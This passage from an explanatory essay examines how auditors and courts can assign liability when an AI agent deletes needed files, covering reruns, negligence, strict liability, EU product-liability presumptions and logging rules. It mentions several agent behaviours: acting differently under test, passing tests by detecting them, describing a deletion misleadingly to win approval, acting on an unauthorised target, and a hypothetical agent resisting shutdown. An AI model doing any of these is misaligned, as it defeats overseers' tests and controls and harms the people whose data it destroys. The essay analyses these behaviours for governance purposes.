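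Suppose 40% of indifferent server agents suspect a test and leave the files alone once they learn that somebody needs the files. The auditor will mistake these agents for careful ones, so her miss rate will be at least 40%. She can look for signs of this in the unchanged reruns. If the agent deleted the files on the night but almost never does so in the reruns, either it behaves differently under test or the deletion was a rare event.

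A third possibility is that she hasn't restored the situation properly. The provider may have updated or retired the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack. A simulated disk may respond faster than the real one, or the log may lack an instruction that the agent had received. Saving a copy of the server and pinning the model version before an incident would avoid much of this, though it would take some storage.

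### What happened on the night

Even perfect reruns measure only the agent's disposition, meaning how often it deletes files in this situation and what changes that rate, but the auditor has to reach a finding about one particular deletion.

Suppose the agent deletes the files in 90% of reruns with the wrong retention date and in 60% with the right one. The wrong date makes deletion more likely, but it may not have changed what the agent did on the actual night. Imagine 100 such nights. With the wrong date, the agent deletes the files on 90 of them, and with the right date it would do so on 60. At least 30 of the 90 deletions therefore depended on the error. The number could be as high as 40 if the agent would have deleted the files with the right date on the ten nights when it kept them with the wrong one. The chance that the wrong date made the difference on the actual night is therefore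 between 33% and 44%, and more reruns would not narrow that range.

If the agent's reasoning from that night survives, the auditor can sometimes use it to narrow the possible explanations. The auditor restarts the model from a point just before the deletion, keeping everything it had already written, and changes the date. If the agent had already decided to delete the files for another reason, the change should make little difference.

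## How law decides when beliefs and alternatives cannot be proved

Even with perfect reruns, the server agent's auditor might know only that the chance that a wrong retention date changed the outcome was between 33% and 44%. A court can't stop at a range because it has to decide who bears the loss. Legal systems therefore use rules that require fewer inferences, and they decide in advance which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

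The table compares some common rules by what the injured person has to establish beyond the harm and its cause.

| Rule | What else she has to establish | Does the AI's own belief matter? | Must she name an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | No | No |
| Negligence | A worthwhile precaution that the defendant did not take | No, only what a careful actor would have expected | Yes |
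| Design defect, safer-design test | A safer design that was feasible | No | Yes |
| Product defect, expected-safety test | Less safety than people may expect | No | No |
| The company's deletion rule, read literally | The agent's belief and its option set | Yes | Yes |

### Paying for every loss

Under *strict liability*, the operator pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the agent was. Suppose losing a set of files does its owner 250 points of harm. As in the earlier discussion of bad outcomes, a prudent deletion loses needed data 2% of the time and a reckless one 10% of the time. If damages equal the harm, the operator expects to pay 5 points for a prudent deletion and 25 for a reckless one. Recklessness therefore adds 20 points to the operator's expected payment, the same amount it adds to the expected harm.

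The operator therefore gains from recklessness only when the shortcut is worth more than the harm. The two increases match whatever the size of the loss, since each is 8% of it. Nobody has to infer what the agent believed, and hindsight bias can't distort the court's view of the decision because the court doesn't judge it.

A prudent operator's 5 points cover harm that its deletions actually cause, though they may look like the result of false alarms. If clearing a disk this way is worth only 3 points, strict liability leads the operator to stop, as it should, because the harm exceeds the benefit.

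To settle causation, the court still has to decide whether the data would have survived if the agent had left it alone. It might not have if the disk was already failing, though an engineer can examine a disk more easily than a belief. If owners trace only half of the losses the agent causes, damages would have to double to deter as well as they would if every loss were traced, but a court that awards only compensation won't double them.

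If courts blame the agent for the loss of files that a failing disk would have destroyed anyway, careful and reckless operators pay equally for the mistake, so it doesn't weaken deterrence. The same is true of mistakes of identity.

Courts also have to estimate the harm. If a court counts the cost of restoring the files but ignores the owner's lost customers, it might award 150 points instead of 250. Recklessness would then raise expected damages by only 12 points. Random errors in the award matter less to a large firm, provided they average out.

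The hardest problem to solve is a firm that can't pay. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) credits Shavell and Summers with showing that such a firm's reachable capital limits its liability, whatever the court awards. Suppose a supplier with 1,000 points of capital risks causing a loss of 10,000. Recklessness adds 800 points of expected harm but only 80 points of expected damages, so the supplier would be reckless for a gain of 100.

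### The precaution nobody took

Under *negligence*, a careful defendant is not liable. The injured person has to show that the defendant failed to take a worthwhile precaution, and she chooses which one to argue. Mark Grady described cases this way in *Untaken Precautions* (1989). The court assesses the precaution she names, so it doesn't have to work out the ideal level of care.

In the server case, she might name moving the files, which would lose 2 points. A reckless deletion has a 10% chance of losing 250 points, so moving the files would have avoided a loss of 25 points on average. If every disk was full, she could name waking an engineer, which would lose perhaps 15. Her claim would fail only if the least burdensome alternative was to let the service stop, which would lose 50. A negligence court can weigh the burden and benefit of waking an engineer without deciding whether it counts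 as a reversible step.

When the claimant names one alternative, the court doesn't have to reconstruct every option the operator had. But the claimant can search for that alternative after the loss has happened. Suppose an operator skipped ten precautions, none of them worthwhile, and a court would wrongly consider each one worthwhile 5% of the time. A claimant who picks one at random wins 5% of the time. If the errors are independent and her lawyer can tell which precaution the court will misjudge, she wins about 40% of the time, because that is the chance that the court would misjudge at least one of the ten.

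The company may also be the one that should have taken the precaution. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, under which people and firms are liable for negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling those who act for them. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a claimant could ask why the server agent had permission to delete backups at all, and a court could answer from the company's settings and emails without knowing what the model believed.

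As in the earlier comparison of audits, making operators pay only when an inquiry finds them at fault deters slightly less than making them pay for every loss, but it spares careful operators most of the cost.

Defect law applies to the product rather than the decision. In many American states, someone who claims that a product's design is defective has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an AI agent, the alternative might be the same model with a gate that holds deletions for approval. Experts could run both designs on the same 1,000 staged nights, compare the losses, and count the legitimate deletions that the gate delays.

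European law does not require the claimant to name an alternative. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect. This test is easier for a claimant who can't inspect the software, but it can give the court less to measure than a specific alternative would if nobody yet knows how much safety people are entitled to expect from a new kind of agent.

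### What a careful agent would have expected

Courts judge negligence by an *objective standard*, based on what a reasonable actor would have expected with the same information, so they don't need to establish what the defendant actually believed. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for such standards in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) because AI programs have no intentions. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by using programs in place of people. Kolt quotes their objection to letting anyone obtain "a reduced duty of care" that way.

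Under an objective standard, the server agent would be at fault even if it had honestly misjudged the billing team's message. This would be harsh on a person doing his best. It seems less harsh when the payer is a company that can retrain the model, though the company would still need to know whether to fix the model's estimates or its priorities.

A more serious objection is that an AI system may know more than the reasonable actor. Suppose the server agent has connected hundreds of old emails and estimates a 30% chance that somebody needs the files. A careful engineer with the same inbox would have estimated 0.5%. The engineer's expected loss is about 1.3 points, so giving up 2 points to move the files isn't worthwhile. By the engineer's standard, the agent did nothing wrong, even though it expected a loss of 75 points.

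The Restatement partly addresses this by taking account of an agent's special skills and knowledge. But the court then has to establish what the agent knew, which the objective standard was meant to avoid.

It is also unclear who the reasonable actor should be. The Restatement refers to the care that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. By this measure, the standard is low if most AI agents are careless, and an unchanged agent can become negligent if the others improve. Kolt adds that expecting more of specialised agents might lead large developers to avoid building them, leaving the work to poorer companies whose agents are less safe.

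Foreseeability raises a similar difficulty. Agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The EU directive has a related defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Proving that the manufacturer itself did not know is not enough, but a developer could argue that no known test would have revealed how its model would behave on a particular night. EU countries may keep existing rules that remove this defence, and may introduce new ones for specific categories of products.

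### Who loses when the evidence is missing

*Disclosure* rules require the party with the evidence to hand it over. Under a *presumption*, the court assumes something is true until somebody proves otherwise. Together, these rules determine which party is worse off when a log is missing, and therefore which party has a reason to keep one.

Suppose courts hear 100 claims, 40 about defective agents and 60 about sound ones. They judge correctly whenever the log exists, but half the logs in each group are missing. The table shows the miss rate β, the false alarm rate α and net detection J before and after developers adjust to the rule.

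| If the log is missing, the court | Before developers adjust | After developers adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the developer | β 50%, α 0%, J 0.50 | β 100%, α 0%, J 0 |
| Presumes a defect | β 0%, α 50%, J 0.50 | β 0%, α 10%, J 0.90 |

Until developers respond to the rule, the court's choice only swaps one error for the other. But clearing developers without logs gives those with defective agents a reason to stop keeping them, and the last column shows the results if they all stop. Presuming a defect gives developers with sound agents a reason to keep logs, and the table shows the results if 90% of them manage it. The case for presuming a defect therefore depends on whether developers can keep better evidence once they have a reason to.

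The directive does not go as far as the second row, because the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in an easily understandable form. Clear presentation could matter a great deal when the evidence is thousands of pages of agent transcripts.

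The court then presumes that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For complex products, the court presumes the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

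The directive's articles don't define "likely". If it means more likely than not, a loss alone may be far from enough. In the earlier server example, only 21% of losses followed a reckless deletion. If defects were as rare as recklessness in that example, a claimant would need some evidence about the agent itself.

The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old directive continues to cover earlier ones. Software counts as a product. A developer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if the cause was a software update under the developer's control or the lack of an update needed for safety.

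Only natural persons can claim, however, and the directive covers neither data used for professional purposes nor property used exclusively for them. Someone whose agent erased the family photographs could use these presumptions, but the company whose billing team lost its backups could not. If the liable firm is insolvent, EU countries may compensate victims through a separate scheme, but this doesn't give other undercapitalised firms a reason to be careful.

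Claims based on fault depend most on beliefs and precautions, but EU law gives claimants no comparable help in proving them. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have provided that help, as laying down common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for such claims about AI. According to Bauer, the European Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and no successor is planned. National rules on evidence therefore still decide most of these cases.

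### Which logs the law requires

A court can only order the disclosure of evidence that exists. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (European Union, 2024), part of the AI Act, requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to help people identify risks, follow the system after its release and monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match. The list doesn't include the options a system considered. A server agent's log could probably meet the general requirement without recording how much space was free on the other disks.

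The server agent may not be covered. The duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reports that the start date for these stand-alone systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Bauer gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems tied to existing product-safety law. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons the burden was heavier than expected.

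How long providers keep the logs may matter more than the delay. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. A provider might therefore lawfully delete a log years before she sues. Since the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, deleting the log might not trigger the presumption of a defect, though she could still try to rely on the presumption for complex products.

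Auditors can check some rules with only a simple log. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a way to check rules about the order of events, such as a ban on transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation. A language model labels the events in the log, and a formal procedure then checks their order. In the paper's tests, this method detected violations better than a language model judging the whole log, and even small labelling models matched or beat frontier judges. If lawmakers made such a rule a mandatory safety requirement, a breach could trigger the presumption of a defect without any evidence of belief. The labels could still be wrong, and an agent can get approval for a deletion by describing it misleadingly.

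### Judging the model instead of the night

Lawmakers can also avoid the question of what happened in a single incident by writing a rule about the model's general behaviour. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, separate the stage a rule targets from when a regulator checks compliance. A rule can restrict how a firm trains a model, which trained models it may deploy, or what outcomes it may cause. A regulator can check compliance with the first two kinds of rule immediately or wait until something goes wrong.

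The main example is a lender whose algorithm approves loans. Defaults depend on the algorithm, the applicants and the economy, so a regulator who looks only at defaults may punish the lender for bad luck. She could instead examine whether the trained algorithm was reasonable given the data available at the time. She can't do this with human loan officers, because no complete description of their future decisions exists before they start work.

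The objection about bad luck applies less to strict liability. In the model of Gillis and colleagues, an outcome rule sanctions firms that fail a pass-or-fail test. Under strict liability, a firm instead pays damages equal to the harm, which gives a risk-neutral firm the right incentive even though luck determines how much it pays each time. Luck matters more when the firm is small or the sanction is a ban.

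A rule about the trained model might allow the server agent to be deployed only if it deletes files described as needed in fewer than one in 1,000 staged cases. Checking this before deployment can prevent the loss, but checking only after a loss saves money because most models never need a full review. The auditor can still test the stored model then by rerunning it. She judges its tendency to delete needed files, which reruns can measure, because they often can't show what it believed on the night.

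This approach works best for a fixed algorithm that turns an application into a decision. An agent with memory and new tools may behave differently from the model that passed the test. A model that can distinguish testing from deployment can also pass without being safe. Gillis and colleagues also assume that the regulator sees the training data and knows how it relates to conditions after deployment. Few regulators of language models could claim this.

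### Penalties that don't reach the agent

All these rules assume that a penalty changes somebody's behaviour. Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling human agents may fail with AI. A principal can dismiss or sue a human agent, or damage their reputation. Shutting down an AI agent may disrupt important work that depends on it, and by default it has no money, freedom or reputation that it cares about. Giving it such concerns could make matters worse, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

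AI agents are hard to monitor because of their speed and scale, and because people who delegate work they can't do well themselves also struggle to judge it. Other AI systems can help, but they share many of the same weaknesses. Kolt also sees some advantages over human agents, since AI agents can keep detailed records automatically and researchers can run experiments on them that nobody could run on a person.

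Kolt's argument about penalties is strongest for a model already in use, since a fine can still affect later versions through training. Kolt also thinks harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence rather than bad motives, which fits the case of an agent that mistakes a pointer for a folder. This explanation is a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because those agents were highly capable and at least one had written that the target was not authorised.

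Kolt therefore looks mainly to the people and companies behind the agent. Under ordinary agency law, a principal is less likely to be liable the more autonomous the agent is, so an operator could reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. Kolt proposes asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. In the PocketOS case, the company could have restricted the access key, the agent's developer could have added a check, and the cloud provider could have stored the backups separately. Kolt gives no formula for dividing liability among them, and the party best able to prevent a loss may also be the least able to pay for it.

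### How large a penalty courts will enforce

Companies can avoid some problems of proof by agreeing on payments in advance. Suppose a provider of AI-assisted work promises to pay a client if the work fails, and the client can prove only 60% of failures. For a job worth 100 points, the promised payment must be about 167 (100 divided by 0.6) to cover the client's losses on average. The contract then applies the same penalty multiplier described earlier. A court that limits payment to actual losses will cut it to 100.

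Bauer's model, published in September 2026, studies how large an enforceable payment a provider can promise a client if the work fails. The promise is meant to show that the provider keeps people who can catch and override the AI's mistakes, because a provider without them couldn't afford it. It works only if the client can prove at least 1/M of failures, where M is the provider's reachable capital or the largest payment courts will enforce, whichever is smaller, divided by the value of the job. If the AI that checks the work shares a base model with the AI that produced it, the two may make the same errors, which makes failures harder to prove and means the payment has to be larger.

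In England, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment allows a payment larger than the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party receiving it. Bauer supposes that keeping capable people in reserve could count as such an interest. But courts would recognise this interest only if such promises worked in the market, which requires courts to enforce large enough payments.

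Expectations can therefore sustain either of two outcomes. If everyone expects courts to enforce only actual losses, no promise works, and courts have no interest to protect. If everyone expects courts to enforce more than actual losses, promises work and courts have a reason to enforce them. With Bauer's numbers for England, the dividing line is 1.77 times the loss. If insurers withdrew cover for long enough and providers' capital fell below that line, enforcement could drop to actual losses and stay there even after the insurers returned. A one-period withdrawal would have no lasting effect.

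Bauer, who also runs a compliance firm, calibrated these numbers from legal sources instead of estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has yet recognised the interest in question. Even if the model is right, the harm may be modest, because Bauer argues that it cannot exceed the cost of drafting contracts that avoid the penalty rule. That rule applies to payments for breach, so the parties could, for example, agree on a low basic fee and a bonus for work that succeeds.
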